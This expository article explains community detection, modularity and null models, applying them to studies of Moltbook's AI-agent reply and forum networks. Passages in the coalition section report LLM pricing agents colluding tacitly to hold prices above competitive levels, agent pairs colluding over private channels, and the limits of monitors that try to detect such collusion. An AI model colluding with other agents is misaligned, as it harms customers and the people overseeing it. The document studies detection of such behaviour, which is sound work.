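# Community detection and its pitfalls in populations of AI agents

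## From records of agent behavior to claims about groups

Community detection methods divide a network into groups using only the pattern of its links. Sociologists, physicists and computer scientists developed them to study networks of friendships, web pages and chemical reactions in cells. Researchers now also apply them to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model (LLM), that post, reply, send messages and carry out tasks with little human direction. Some agents interact in public, as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and others work in private teams.

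Papers that report groups of agents often fail to separate three claims: that an algorithm returned groups, that the groups are stronger than chance would produce, and that the members of a group coordinate. A single run of the algorithm establishes the first claim. The second requires comparing the groups with those the same algorithm finds in random networks. The third concerns how agents respond to one another, which dividing a network into groups cannot settle, however clear the division looks.

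### Building the network

A network, or graph, is a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes here are usually agents. If a log shows that agent A replied to agent B four times, an analyst can draw an arrow from A to B with weight 4, drop the direction, or record only that the two had contact. The degree of a node is the number of its edges or, if the edges are weighted, the sum of their weights.

Many logs don't record direct contact between agents, only which forums they posted in or what they wrote. The analyst links each agent to these forums or pieces of content, then links any two agents that share one, a step known as projection. Research on human social media works this way. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023) describes methods that link accounts to traces such as posting times or sequences of hashtags, then project these links onto the accounts. It also describes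 a method that scores the similarity of every pair of accounts and gradually removes weak links; the accounts that stay connected longest count as the most coordinated. Other researchers keep only the links above a fixed cutoff. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) rejects the fixed cutoff and repeats community detection at different levels of similarity.

So one log can yield many networks, and the meaning of an edge depends on how the analyst defined it. A reply edge records an interaction between two agents, while a similarity edge records only that they resemble each other. Two agents that run on the same model with similar prompts may resemble each other closely even if neither has read anything the other wrote.

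### What an algorithm returns

Here, a community is a set of nodes more densely linked to each other than to the rest of the network. The term describes a pattern of links and does not imply intent. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call community detection ill-defined, with no universal definition of a community and no universal way to validate an algorithm. Most algorithms return a partition, which places every node in exactly one group.

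To choose among partitions, an algorithm needs a score. The most common one is modularity, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed as a measure of the strength of a division. Counting the edges between groups will not do as a score. As Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, points out, one can always reach zero such edges by putting every node into a single group. Modularity instead asks for more edges inside groups than one would expect if the edges fell at random:

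Q = (1/2m) Σ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m], summed over all ordered pairs i, j in the same group

Here m is the number of edges in the network, Aᵢⱼ is the number of edges between nodes i and j, and kᵢ is the degree of node i. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected number of edges between i and j if the network is rewired at random while each node keeps its degree. Cutting every edge in half leaves 2m loose ends, of which kᵢ belong to i and kⱼ to j. When the ends are rejoined at random, each of i's kᵢ ends meets one of j's with a probability of about kⱼ/2m.

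Q is easier to calculate by hand if the terms are grouped by community. A community with L internal edges, whose members' degrees add up to d, contributes L/m − (d/2m)² to Q.

Take six agents: a, b and c have all exchanged messages with one another, so have d, e and f, and a single edge between c and d connects the two triangles. The network has 7 edges. Agents c and d have degree 3 and the other four have degree 2, so the degrees in each triangle add up to 7, out of 14 in all. If each triangle is a group, 6 of the 7 edges lie inside groups, and

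Q = 6/7 − [(7/14)² + (7/14)²] = 6/7 − 1/2 = 0.357

No other partition of this network scores as high. Moving c into the group with d, e and f leaves 5 edges inside groups and lowers Q to 0.122. Putting all six agents in one group gives a Q of 0, and putting each in its own group gives −0.173.

Larger networks have too many partitions to try them all, so algorithms search for a good one. Newman's method computes an eigenvector of a matrix built from the bracketed terms above and splits the nodes by the signs of its entries, much like spectral clustering. It can leave a network undivided when no split has positive modularity. Older graph partitioning methods always divided the network, because they were made for jobs such as spreading tasks over a fixed number of processors, where the user needed a division whether or not a good one existed.

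Even a well-studied network may have more than one good partition. The standard test case records friendships in a US karate club of 34 members that split in two after a dispute. Newman's method recovers the two factions exactly. But Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, used a different method to score many two-way divisions of the same club and found two separate peaks in the scores. The lower peak matched the factions, while the higher one separated leaders from followers, which is also a reasonable way to divide a club. They also proved that a network alone never determines a unique correct partition, since different processes with different true groups can generate the same edges.

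### What chance returns

Showing that groups exceed chance requires a null model, which represents chance as a random network that keeps chosen features of the real one and varies everything else. The simplest null model, a uniform random network, keeps only the numbers of nodes and edges, so every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked. A degree-preserving null model also keeps each agent's degree (its number of links) while randomizing which agents are linked.

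The choice of null model matters a lot when a few agents are very active. Suppose 500 agents have 1,000 edges among them, and two of the agents have 100 edges each. The uniform model predicts 0.008 edges between any given pair, so if these two share 5 edges, they have more than 600 times the expected number. But a model that accounts for each agent's degree predicts 100 × 100/2,000 = 5 edges between them. Their high overall activity is enough to explain their contact with each other.

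A positive modularity score Q does not by itself show that a network has more community structure than expected by chance. The formula subtracts a degree-based expectation, but that expectation is for a partition fixed in advance. An algorithm searches many partitions and keeps the one with the highest score, so it can find a positive Q even in a random network.

Six agents are few enough to check this completely. There are 54 possible networks in which c and d have degree 3, the other four agents have degree 2, and no pair has more than one edge. Every one of them has some partition with a modularity of at least 0.12. Six consist of two triangles joined by an edge and so reach 0.357; none of the other 48 exceeds 0.204. A random draw from the 54 therefore does as well as the original network 11% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. With only six nodes,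 even the textbook picture of two communities is weak evidence. Stronger evidence requires more data. The same procedure works for larger networks: an analyst generates many random networks with the same degrees, runs the same algorithm on each, and checks where the real score falls among the results.

Another approach includes chance from the start by using a stochastic block model (SBM), a random network in which the probability of an edge depends only on the groups of its two nodes. For the six agents, that probability might be 0.9 within a group and 0.1 between groups. Fitting an SBM means looking for the groups and probabilities that best account for the observed edges. An SBM can also describe groups with few or no internal edges, such as a set of agents who all reply to one hub and never to each other. This flexibility is why Peel and colleagues, who fitted an SBM, found leaders and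 followers in the karate club. A degree-corrected SBM also lets nodes in the same group differ in degree, and its best partition of the club is closer to the factions.

Peixoto (2021) recommends statistical methods like these over purely descriptive ones for separating structure from randomness, and warns that descriptive methods give misleading answers when used for that purpose. An SBM can be fitted with a penalty for extra groups, and the best fit may then be a single group. This result does not prove that there are no separate groups, because real groups can affect the edges so weakly that they fall below a detectability threshold.

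Researchers also need to say how well two partitions agree, for instance when they rerun an algorithm or compare its groups with known labels. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) does this by counting pairs of agents. Compare the two triangles with the partition that moves c across. Six agents form 15 pairs. The triangles put 6 pairs together, the altered partition puts 7 together, and 4 pairs are together in both. If one shuffled the agents at random but kept the group sizes, the expected overlap would be 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 pairs. The index divides the surplus over chance by the largest possible surplus, taking the average of 6 and 7 as the maximum:

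ARI = (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

Identical partitions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. A cruder measure, the share of agent pairs that both partitions group together or both separate, would give this comparison 10 out of 15, or 0.67, which understates how serious it is to misplace one agent in six.

A high ARI between two runs shows that an algorithm is stable, but it can return the same wrong groups each time. Agreement with outside labels is more informative, though what it shows depends on the label. If the groups match the underlying model that each agent runs on, they show that agents with the same model behave alike or seek out the same agents, but not that they share a plan. A low ARI between groups and labels is even harder to interpret. Peel and colleagues list four possible reasons for it: the labels are unrelated to the network, the labels and the groups reflect different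 aspects of it, the network has no detectable groups, or the algorithm failed.

### From a community to a coalition

Cooperative game theory studies which coalitions would form and last among players who can make binding agreements. It assigns each possible coalition S a value v(S), the total payoff its members can secure by acting together. AI agents on a forum have no courts to enforce their agreements, so we define a coalition more loosely, as a set of agents that act jointly toward a shared goal, each adjusting to the others.

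Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, apply a formal model of coalition formation to LLMs. Each agent has scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A coalition's value is the highest score among its members on each skill, averaged over the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members. The members split this value equally. A partition is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another coalition or be alone. In 2,400 trials with six agents running on 2024 models, 73.2% of the partitions were stable when a prompt led the agents through the costs and benefits of each coalition, compared with 41.8% when the prompt was a plain question.

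These percentages measure what the agents said they preferred, since Guo and colleagues checked stability by asking them. By the study's own formula, no coalition should have formed. In its worked example with three agents, each agent earns at least 0.30 alone, about 0.10 in a pair, and 0.02 when all three join. With the scores of the six models in the experiment, each agent is worth more than 0.5 alone and less than 0.2 in any group. The study is still useful because it defines a coalition by what members gain and whether they would leave, and a record of who replied to whom shows neither.

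The example of the six agents shows how much communities and coalitions can differ. Suppose a, b and c each have instructions to answer questions about programming, and each often meets the other two in the same threads. They form a community, but they pursue no goal jointly, and if one of them disappeared, the other two would go on as before. Suppose also that a and f have agreed, over a channel that the log does not cover, to promote the same product, and that they avoid replying to each other in public. They form a coalition, but the best partition of the network puts them in different groups.

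AI agents have coordinated without contact in pricing experiments. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents sell competing products over many rounds. Two agents instructed to maximize long-run profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level without communicating, so a network built from their messages would show no link between them.

High prices alone do not prove a coalition, however. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that LLM agents also kept prices up against simple undercutting rules, by setting a high price that the rules then responded to. Only the agents were steering prices in that case, because the rules followed a formula. Mutual adjustment is better evidence of a coalition. When Keppo and colleagues limited one agent's access to market data, including its rival's past prices, the markup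 fell from 22% to 7%, which suggests that the agents had been relying on what they saw of each other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues in which agents raised prices after their competitors did and avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation.

When agents talk to each other, their words and actions can differ. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a cooperative team a private channel and measured whether the pair did better than their teammates, relative to the best choices open to each. An LLM judge also rated their messages for signs of collusion. When the agents were not told to collude, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but the judge's score rose by at least one point in only 2. Eleven out of 19 is close to what coin flips would give, so this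 is thin evidence that the private channel caused hidden collusion. When the researchers told the pair to maximize their own joint reward, both measures rose in 15 of the 19 models. In other tests, agents planned to collude in their messages but then often chose actions that were not collusive. An auditor who checked only messages or only actions would misjudge some of these pairs. Nakamura and colleagues also knew from the start which agents to watch, but someone who turns to community detection does not.

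Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested for coordination in groups whose members could not communicate. Ten agents each guessed a number, the guesses had to add up to a hidden target, and the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react to this feedback in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they must respond differently to succeed. Riedl measured how well the agents' current guesses predicted the group's next state, then compared the results with data shuffled in two ways. The first shuffle mixed up which agent made which guess, to test whether agents kept stable roles. The second shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserves individual habits but destroys the alignment between agents. Because shared feedback can also produce alignment that a time shift destroys, Riedl added a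 baseline with no interaction effects between agents. Agents showed complementary, goal-directed behavior when they had distinct personas and were prompted to think about what the others might do. With the plain instructions, their behavior was linked over time but showed little coordinated alignment.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a claim of emergence needs a criterion that data could refute. Their criterion is that the parts jointly carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. This is a demanding test of joint behavior, but it does not by itself identify the goal that the agents share. Goals are also a problem in research on people. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, define coordination by actors, activities and goals,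 but concede that the actors may not all have the same goal, or any explicit goal. In the karate club, for example, one member supported the president in the dispute but joined the instructor's faction because he was two weeks from his black belt exam and would otherwise have had to start again as a novice.

When people monitor large numbers of agents, a false alarm takes up reviewers' time, may stop agents that are doing useful work, and makes reviewers take the next alarm less seriously. A missed coalition keeps operating, and the harm it does depends on what its members have access to. When coalitions are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose an algorithm divides a population into 200 groups, 2 of which are coalitions, and a follow-up test catches 90% of coalitions and wrongly flags 5% of the other groups. The monitor should expect about 10 false alarms for every 2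 real ones. That is tolerable if an alarm leads someone to read the logs, but much less so if it triggers an automatic shutdown. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), which looks for collusion in the internal activity of models, finds that no known test is best in every case when the colluding subgroup is unknown. Its detectors were fitted to agents that had instructions to collude, and they carried over only partly to agents that had begun to collude on their own.

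## The Moltbook reply network: how much modularity chance produces

Moltbook is a Reddit-like site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and reply to each other's comments in topic forums called submolts. By February 12 it had over 2.6 million registered agents, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Most earlier studies had followed fewer than 50 agents at a time, so public records of a population this size were new.

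It is unclear how many of these accounts were agents acting on their own. Moltbook's rules let only verified agents post, while humans could watch. But the security firm Wiz found the site's database unprotected, with records of about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per person. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. A node in a Moltbook network therefore represents an account, which may belong to an independent agent, a person posing as one, or an owner who runs dozens of agents.

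### A network that beat its rewired copies

For *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) collected every post they could get through the site's public interface on the morning of February 2. They drew an arrow from each comment's author to the author of the parent comment or, for a top-level comment, to the author of the post. They left out self-replies and weighted each arrow by the number of replies it represented. The network has 17,417 agents and 161,320 arrows.

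To look for communities, Hou and Ji ignored the direction of the links and ran greedy modularity maximization. This algorithm starts with each agent in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger gives the highest modularity score Q. They compared the results with those from randomly rewired copies of the network, in which each agent kept its numbers of incoming and outgoing links. Moltbook had substantially higher modularity than the copies, and its communities were more equal in size.

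That is the right kind of comparison, and many papers skip it. But the values of Q for Moltbook and the copies appear only as marks on a chart, and the text doesn't state how many copies there were. "Substantially higher" could describe a score of 0.25 against 0.20, or 0.60 against 0.20. Judging such a gap requires a rough idea of how much modularity chance alone produces in a network of this size and density.

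### Why random networks score high

Even a random network can get a positive Q, because the algorithm keeps the best of many partitions. In 2004 Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed how much difference this makes. One of their examples has 200 nodes, with a 2% chance of an edge between any two, which gives about 400 edges. If someone divides the nodes into seven equal groups without looking at the edges, each group should contain about 8 of them. Yet there is typically some division in which each group contains about 36. It puts 7 × 36 = 252 edges inside groups, so

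Q = 252/400 − 1/7 = 0.49

For any particular group of that size, the probability of having 36 internal edges is less than one in a trillion. But there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to divide 200 nodes into seven groups of nearly equal size, and the algorithm can choose any of them. As a result, a network with no groups scores higher than the two triangles in the previous section, which scored 0.357.

Guimerà and colleagues attributed these scores to random fluctuations in where the edges fall. Later work suggests that such fluctuations are not necessary. In *Universal lower bound for community structure of sparse graphs*, Agdur, Kamčev and Skerman (2023) proved that, under mild conditions, every large network, however orderly, has a partition that scores at least some constant divided by the square root of the mean degree. The main exception is a network in which a minority of nodes holds at least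 half of the edge ends. For example, if the nodes form two groups and the only edges link every node in one group to every node in the other, the best possible Q is zero.

The proof's lower bound on Q is small, at most 0.06 for a network as dense as Moltbook's. Moltbook may also be close to the theorem's exception, since Hou and Ji found that the top 10% of agents received almost half of all incoming interactions. Even so, a positive Q is not in itself a discovery, because nearly every sparse network has one.

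### Estimating the chance score

For random networks there is a more precise estimate. In 2006 Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, showed that finding the best partition is equivalent to finding the lowest-energy state of a spin glass, a disordered magnet that physicists had already studied in detail. Each node corresponds to a small magnet, and the direction in which it points corresponds to its group. Known results for the spin glass then give the score of the best partition of a random network into q equal groups:

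Q ≈ 2u/√k

Here k is the mean degree, and u depends on the number of groups, q. The value of u is 0.384 for two groups, rises to a maximum of 0.485 for five, and falls to 0.442 for ten. Using the maximum gives Q ≈ 0.97/√k. (The full formula has an extra factor that is very close to 1 in large, sparse networks.) For the 200 nodes above, whose mean degree is 4, the formula gives 0.485, close to the modularity of 0.49 for the seven groups.

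This was a physicist's calculation rather than a proof. Guimerà and colleagues had proposed a different rule, in which the score is inversely proportional to the mean degree k raised to the power of 2/3. McDiarmid and Skerman (2018) proved in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* that the square root is correct. When the mean degree is at least 1 and the network is not almost complete, the best score lies between a/√k and b/√k for two fixed constants a and b, with probability approaching 1 as the network grows. So making a random network four times as dense roughly halves its chance score. The proof does not confirm the figure of 0.97, which remains an approximation.

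Each arrow in the Moltbook network has two ends, so the mean degree is 2 × 161,320/17,417 = 18.5, or slightly less once mutual replies merge into one edge. With this mean degree, the formula gives a modularity of about 0.23 by chance.

The formula is less reliable for sparse networks because it assumes five groups, and sparse random networks break up into many more. Reichardt and Bornholdt therefore offered a second estimate, which splits the network in two at the best place, then splits each half in the same way, and continues as long as Q rises. In their simulations with 10,000 nodes, this matched both the scores and the numbers of groups well. The table compares the two estimates with a floor from a simpler argument.

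| Mean degree | 0.97/√k | Repeated halving | Floor from trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | none | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The floor exists because every connected part of a network contains a tree, a set of edges that joins all its nodes without forming a loop. Removing a few of the tree's edges breaks it into many small pieces. If each piece becomes a group, nearly all the tree's edges lie inside groups, and the term that modularity subtracts is close to zero because no group is large. So Q must be at least about the share of all edges that belong to the trees. In a large random network with a mean degree of 2, that share is 84%.

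The formula's 0.69 for a mean degree of 2 is therefore impossible in a large network. Repeated halving also fails at that mean degree, because it predicts a negative number of edges between the halves. When the mean degree is below 0.94, the formula gives a score above 1, which modularity cannot reach. McDiarmid and Skerman proved that the true value is close to 1 up to a mean degree of 1. They also cite a proof that the value is between 0.66 and 0.81 for random networks in which every node has exactly three edges. The formula gives 0.56 for those networks.

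At Moltbook's density the two estimates nearly agree, but both assume that agents have similar degrees, and Moltbook's agents don't. In *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, Reichardt and Bornholdt replaced 1/√k with the mean of the square roots of the degrees, divided by the mean degree. Suppose 90% of agents have 8 partners each and 10% have 113. The mean is still 18.5, but the estimated chance score drops from 0.23 to 0.19. For a given mean, uneven degrees always lower this estimate. But the approximation is too low for sparse networks, and a network with a few hubs may have a large, sparse outer region.

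A greedy algorithm also tends to miss the best partition, so it may score below any of these estimates even on a random network. This is a good reason to prefer rewired copies to a formula, because the same algorithm, with the same weaknesses, runs on both the real network and the copies. Someone who wants to know whether a particular algorithm's output is surprising needs that comparison, though Reichardt and Bornholdt saw its dependence on the algorithm as a drawback. The formula is more useful as a quick check when a paper reports Q without any null model.

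*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a modularity of 0.303 for another version of the reply network, whose density suggests that chance alone would produce about 0.20. A random network with a mean degree of 4 can score around 0.6, so it makes little sense to treat any modularity above 0.25 or 0.3 as a sign of community structure, as researchers sometimes do.

### Trees and audiences

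A tree can have a Q near 1 even though it has no dense groups. It has only as many edges as it needs to connect its nodes, so every connected part of it is as sparse as possible. *Communities and bottlenecks* (Bagrow, 2012) calculated a Q of 0.91 for a regular tree divided into its main branches, where every node except those at the tips has 11 neighbors. A standard algorithm reached 0.98 on trees that branched at random. Each branch connects to the rest of the tree by a single edge, and that isolation raises modularity whether or not the branch is dense inside.

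Forums can produce something similar. Suppose ten agents each write a popular post. Each post draws replies from a different set of 99 agents, who never reply to anyone else, and nine replies among the authors link them in a chain. If each author is grouped with their 99 repliers, 990 of the 999 edges lie inside groups and Q is 0.89. The algorithm has found ten audiences rather than ten tight communities, since no two repliers have ever exchanged a message.

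Rewiring the network while keeping every agent's degree still leaves most of the ten authors' edges going to agents with only one edge, because the ten can have at most 45 edges among themselves. Every network with these degrees and at most one edge per pair has a partition with a modularity of at least 0.86, so the observed 0.89 is at most 0.03 above what the degrees alone would produce.

Moltbook's reply network tends toward this structure. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports that the median agent replies to one other agent, while the mean is 11.7. Hou and Ji found that agents with many links connect mainly to agents with few, even more than in the rewired copies. Li and colleagues also found prominent hubs and little reciprocity. A raw Q from such a network would be hard to interpret on its own, so Hou and Ji were right to compare it with copies that keep the hubs.

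Significance tests on individual groups don't fully solve the problem. Bagrow used a test that finds the member with the fewest links inside its group and calculates the probability that it would have at least that many if its links were placed at random. In one regular tree, about 91% of the groups passed, although none was dense. In a nearly treelike network of 133,319 mathematicians and their advisers, Q was 0.95 but only 2.4% of the groups passed. The results differ because the test measures departure from a particular kind of randomness, and a regular tree is far from random.

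### Significant but small

In the previous section, the split of six agents into two clear triangles was not significant by the usual standard. The Moltbook reply network has 161,320 edges, so even a tiny departure from chance would be significant.

McDiarmid and Skerman give a formula that shows why. In a random network with m edges, the probability that the best Q differs from its average by t or more is less than

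2e^(−t²m/2)

For 161,320 edges, this is about 0.0006 for a difference of 0.01 and about 2 in 100 trillion for a difference of 0.02. The theorem covers random networks in which all pairs are equally likely to be linked, so it doesn't apply directly to rewired copies with hubs, but it gives a sense of how little the scores of random networks this size vary.

A difference of 0.01 in modularity means very little in practice. Moving one edge in a hundred from between groups to inside them is enough to produce it. If 99% of Moltbook's reply links were random and the rest came from agents that shared an interest in cryptocurrency, a comparison with rewired copies could well detect the departure from randomness. The result would be real but almost useless as a description of how the forum works.

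Hou and Ji summarize each comparison with a z-score, which is the gap between the real value and the average of the copies, divided by the standard deviation of the copies. A gap of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives a z-score of 20, as does a gap of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.01. As networks grow, the standard deviation shrinks, so the same gap gives a larger z-score. The gap is the effect size and is more informative than the z-score, but a paper that reports only "significantly higher modularity" omits it.

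A network can contain real groups even if its modularity is no higher than chance would produce. Reichardt and Bornholdt tested networks of 128 nodes in four equal groups, with 16 edges per node. If 7 of a node's edges go to its own group, against 4 expected by chance, the correct partition has a modularity of only 7/16 − 1/4 = 0.19. In a random network with the same density, the search can find a partition with a modularity of about 0.23.

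### What rewiring destroys

If Moltbook's modularity is much higher than that of its rewired copies, we can safely conclude that something besides the agents' activity levels shapes who replies to whom. But rewiring destroys nearly everything about a forum except activity levels, so many ordinary features could explain the difference.

Threads may explain some of the modularity. If agent A writes a post, B comments on it, and C both comments on the post and replies to B, the three form a triangle within a few minutes. Topics matter too, since an agent instructed to follow the markets will mostly meet other agents that do the same. Timing also matters because many agents check a forum on a schedule and see whatever is new, so two agents with the same schedule will meet more often than two that are active twelve hours apart. A person with thirty agents might also have them reply to one another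 to make a post look popular.

All of these would raise modularity above that of the copies, and so would an alliance among agents. Only the case of the owner with thirty agents comes close to coordination, and the owner may be doing all of the coordinating.

A better test would use a stricter null model, one that keeps the ordinary features and randomizes only what remains. *Combinatorial approach to Modularity* (2010) notes that analysts can define modularity with null models that are more or less restrictive than the usual one. For Moltbook, an obvious choice is to keep the submolt and the hour of each reply:

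1. Label every reply with its submolt and the hour in which it appeared.
2. Pick two replies with the same label, say from A to B and from C to D, and swap their targets, so that A replies to D and C replies to B. Reject any swap that makes an agent reply to itself.
3. Repeat until the replies within each submolt and hour are thoroughly mixed.
4. Build the network from the mixed replies exactly as before, run the same algorithm and record Q.
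5. Do all this many times to get a distribution of chance scores.

In the stricter model, every agent still sends and receives the same number of replies in each submolt and each hour, but its partners within them are random. Suppose Moltbook's reply network had a modularity of 0.40, ordinary rewired copies averaged 0.20, and copies from the stricter model averaged 0.37. Shared forums and hours would then account for 0.17 of the 0.20 excess. Threads, common owners, lasting ties and any alliances would together account for the remaining 0.03. An analyst could go further by swapping replies only within a thread.

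The data for such a test exist, at least for the platform's first days. The public copy of Moltbook that Li and colleagues used records each post's submolt and time, and the structure of the replies.

The stricter model can miss real coalitions. If a submolt has only one reply in a given hour, there is nothing to swap. When most replies fall into such small cells, the copies barely differ from the original, and even a strong alliance would go unnoticed. Using days instead of hours makes the cells larger but controls less well for timing. The model could also miss a coalition whose members set up their own submolt and posted there at agreed times, because the copies keep each submolt's activity and timing and so would reproduce most of the pattern. Modularity higher than in the stricter model's copies would therefore be better evidence of something unusual than modularity higher than in ordinary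 rewired networks, but a coalition could still exist without it.

Hou and Ji also found that Moltbook had fewer groups of three agents that replied to each other in both directions than rewired networks did, which is another reason to be cautious about inferring alliances. Members of a coalition adjust to one another, and in a public forum one might expect some of that to appear as mutual replies. This is weak evidence, since agents could coordinate elsewhere, but even when modularity is high, groups of agents that seldom answer each other look more like audiences than teams.

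### When a description is enough

Peixoto distinguishes between descriptive and inferential methods of community detection. A descriptive method looks for a division that meets some standard, such as high modularity. An inferential method, such as fitting a stochastic block model, estimates which groups, if any, the data support. Some researchers would object that this testing misses the point because they only want a useful summary of a large network. Peixoto suggests that they need an inferential method if their conclusions would change when the network turned out to be completely random.

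A partition with few edges between groups can be useful whether the edges came from friendship, scheduling or chance. Moltbook's engineers could use one to spread agents over several servers so that few messages had to travel between them. A moderator could use one to divide 17,417 agents into batches for review while keeping related conversations together.

Bagrow also defends description by arguing that the groups of mathematicians that failed the significance test might still correspond to real schools of research. Outside information, such as each person's field, could show that members of a group have something in common even though the links alone do not. This is a fair point, but the evidence then comes from the outside information, and the match between fields and groups needs its own comparison with chance.

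Hou and Ji's map of Moltbook's communities works as a description, but their broader conclusion is an inference. They argue that agent societies have "fundamentally different internal organizing principles" from human ones, and they cite Moltbook's high modularity with balanced community sizes as part of the difference. That conclusion would fail if the links were random. It also needs a comparison with the modularity of human networks, which the study did not make. Hou and Ji compared Moltbook with published figures for human networks on measures such as clustering and path length, but they compared its modularity only with that of its own rewired copies. Human networks may well be more modular than their own rewired copies too, by as much or more. Hou and Ji acknowledge that people wrote the agents' prompts and goals, so some of the structure may come from those choices or from the design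 of the site.

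## Agents who post in the same forums: groups made by building the network

Many Moltbook agents post without answering anyone, so a network of replies shows little about them. An alternative is to link agents that use the same forums. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Let There Be Claws* for the site's first twelve days, January 28 to February 8, and also built a network of comments. Their data include 20,040 posts by 10,191 agents in 759 forums, called submolts. They describe their choices and tried several, so readers can check how much the community structure depends on how they built the network.

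### How a forum becomes a clique

The starting point is a two-mode network, which has two kinds of node, agents and forums, and edges only between an agent and a forum. Price and colleagues drew an edge wherever an agent had written at least one post in a forum, which gave 12,039 edges. They then projected this network onto the agents:

1. Take one forum and list the agents that posted there.
2. Link every pair of agents on the list.
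3. Do the same for every other forum, adding to the weight of an edge when a pair shares more than one.

The second step turns each forum into a clique, a set of nodes in which every pair has an edge. A forum with k posters produces k(k − 1)/2 edges, so 5 posters produce 10 edges and 100 posters produce 4,950. The projected network has 31,995,740 edges, which connect 62% of all possible pairs. A single forum with 8,000 posters would produce almost the same number, 31,996,000, so nearly all the edges probably come from the main forum, m/general.

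Two agents that both posted in m/general may have little else in common. Li and colleagues found that the forum held 70% of posts in an overlapping dataset and had no dominant topic.

The 88.3% of agents that posted in only one forum also give an algorithm very little information. Such an agent's neighbors are the other posters in that forum, and an algorithm will usually group it with them. The resulting groups largely repeat forum membership, which the analyst already knew. Only the other 1,191 agents, with 3,039 of the 12,039 edges, provide any information about which forums go together.

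Projection also creates triangles. In the projected network, when one agent has edges to two others, those two also have an edge to each other 99.1% of the time, compared with 2.6% in the comment network. The paper *backbone* (2019), which describes software for analyzing projections, points out that even a random two-mode network becomes highly clustered when projected, so the high figure is not evidence of a close-knit society.

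Modularity rises for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 agents each choose one of 50 forums at random, and each forum ends up with 20 agents. The projection consists of 50 separate cliques, and dividing the agents by forum gives a modularity of Q = 1 − 1/50 = 0.98, even though the agents chose their forums independently.

The rewiring test from the previous section would make this result look like a discovery, because random networks with the same 19 edges per agent score only about 0.22. The analyst should instead shuffle which agents posted in which forums, keeping the number of forums per agent and of posters per forum fixed, and then project each shuffled copy. In this example every copy also scores 0.98, so the excess over chance is zero.

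Projection discards information that no later test can recover. *Bi-clique Communities* (2007) gives three two-mode networks that all project to the same clique of four nodes. For instance, four agents that all posted in one forum produce the same six edges as four agents where each pair shares a different forum. The second pattern is much stronger evidence of a connection because it requires six shared forums rather than one.

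### How much a shared forum should count

Price and colleagues considered three ways to weight the edges. The table shows them applied to a forum with 1,001 posters and one with 5.

| | Overlap count | Degree-normalized | Pair-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from one shared forum with k posters | 1 | 1/(k − 1) | 2/[k(k − 1)] |
| Pair sharing only the large forum | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| Pair sharing only the small forum | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
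| Pair sharing both | 2 | 0.251 | 0.100002 |
| Total weight from the large forum | 500,500 | 500.5 | 1 |
| Total weight from the small forum | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |

The overlap count gives each pair of agents in a forum the same weight whether the forum has 1,001 agents or 5, so the large forum adds 50,050 times as much total weight as the small one. Pair-normalization gives both forums the same total weight. Price and colleagues chose degree-normalization, which gives the large forum 200 times the total weight of the small one but makes each of its edges very weak.

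With this weighting, a forum with k posters gives each of them k − 1 edges of weight 1/(k − 1), which add up to 1. An agent's weighted degree is therefore the number of forums it shares with at least one other agent. When Price and colleagues selected the 100 agents with the highest weighted degree, they were selecting those that had posted in the most forums, on a site where most agents post in one.

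The reverse projection, which links forums that share agents, has a similar weakness. Price and colleagues linked any two of the 40 largest submolts if at least one agent had posted in both, and found 267 links and three communities. A single agent that posted in 20 of these submolts would create 190 links by itself.

### Five modularity scores for one site

Price and colleagues report four scores, and *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports another, 0.352, from May 2026.

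| Network | Agents | Resolution (γ) | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared forums, agents with the highest weighted degree, weaker half of edges removed | 100 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Shared forums, without forums of more than 100 members | 804 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Shared forums, strongest 10% of edges | 9,999 | 2 | 0.653 |
| Comments | 14,067 | 2 | 0.299 |
| Interactions, Ting and colleagues | about 380 | not stated | 0.352 |

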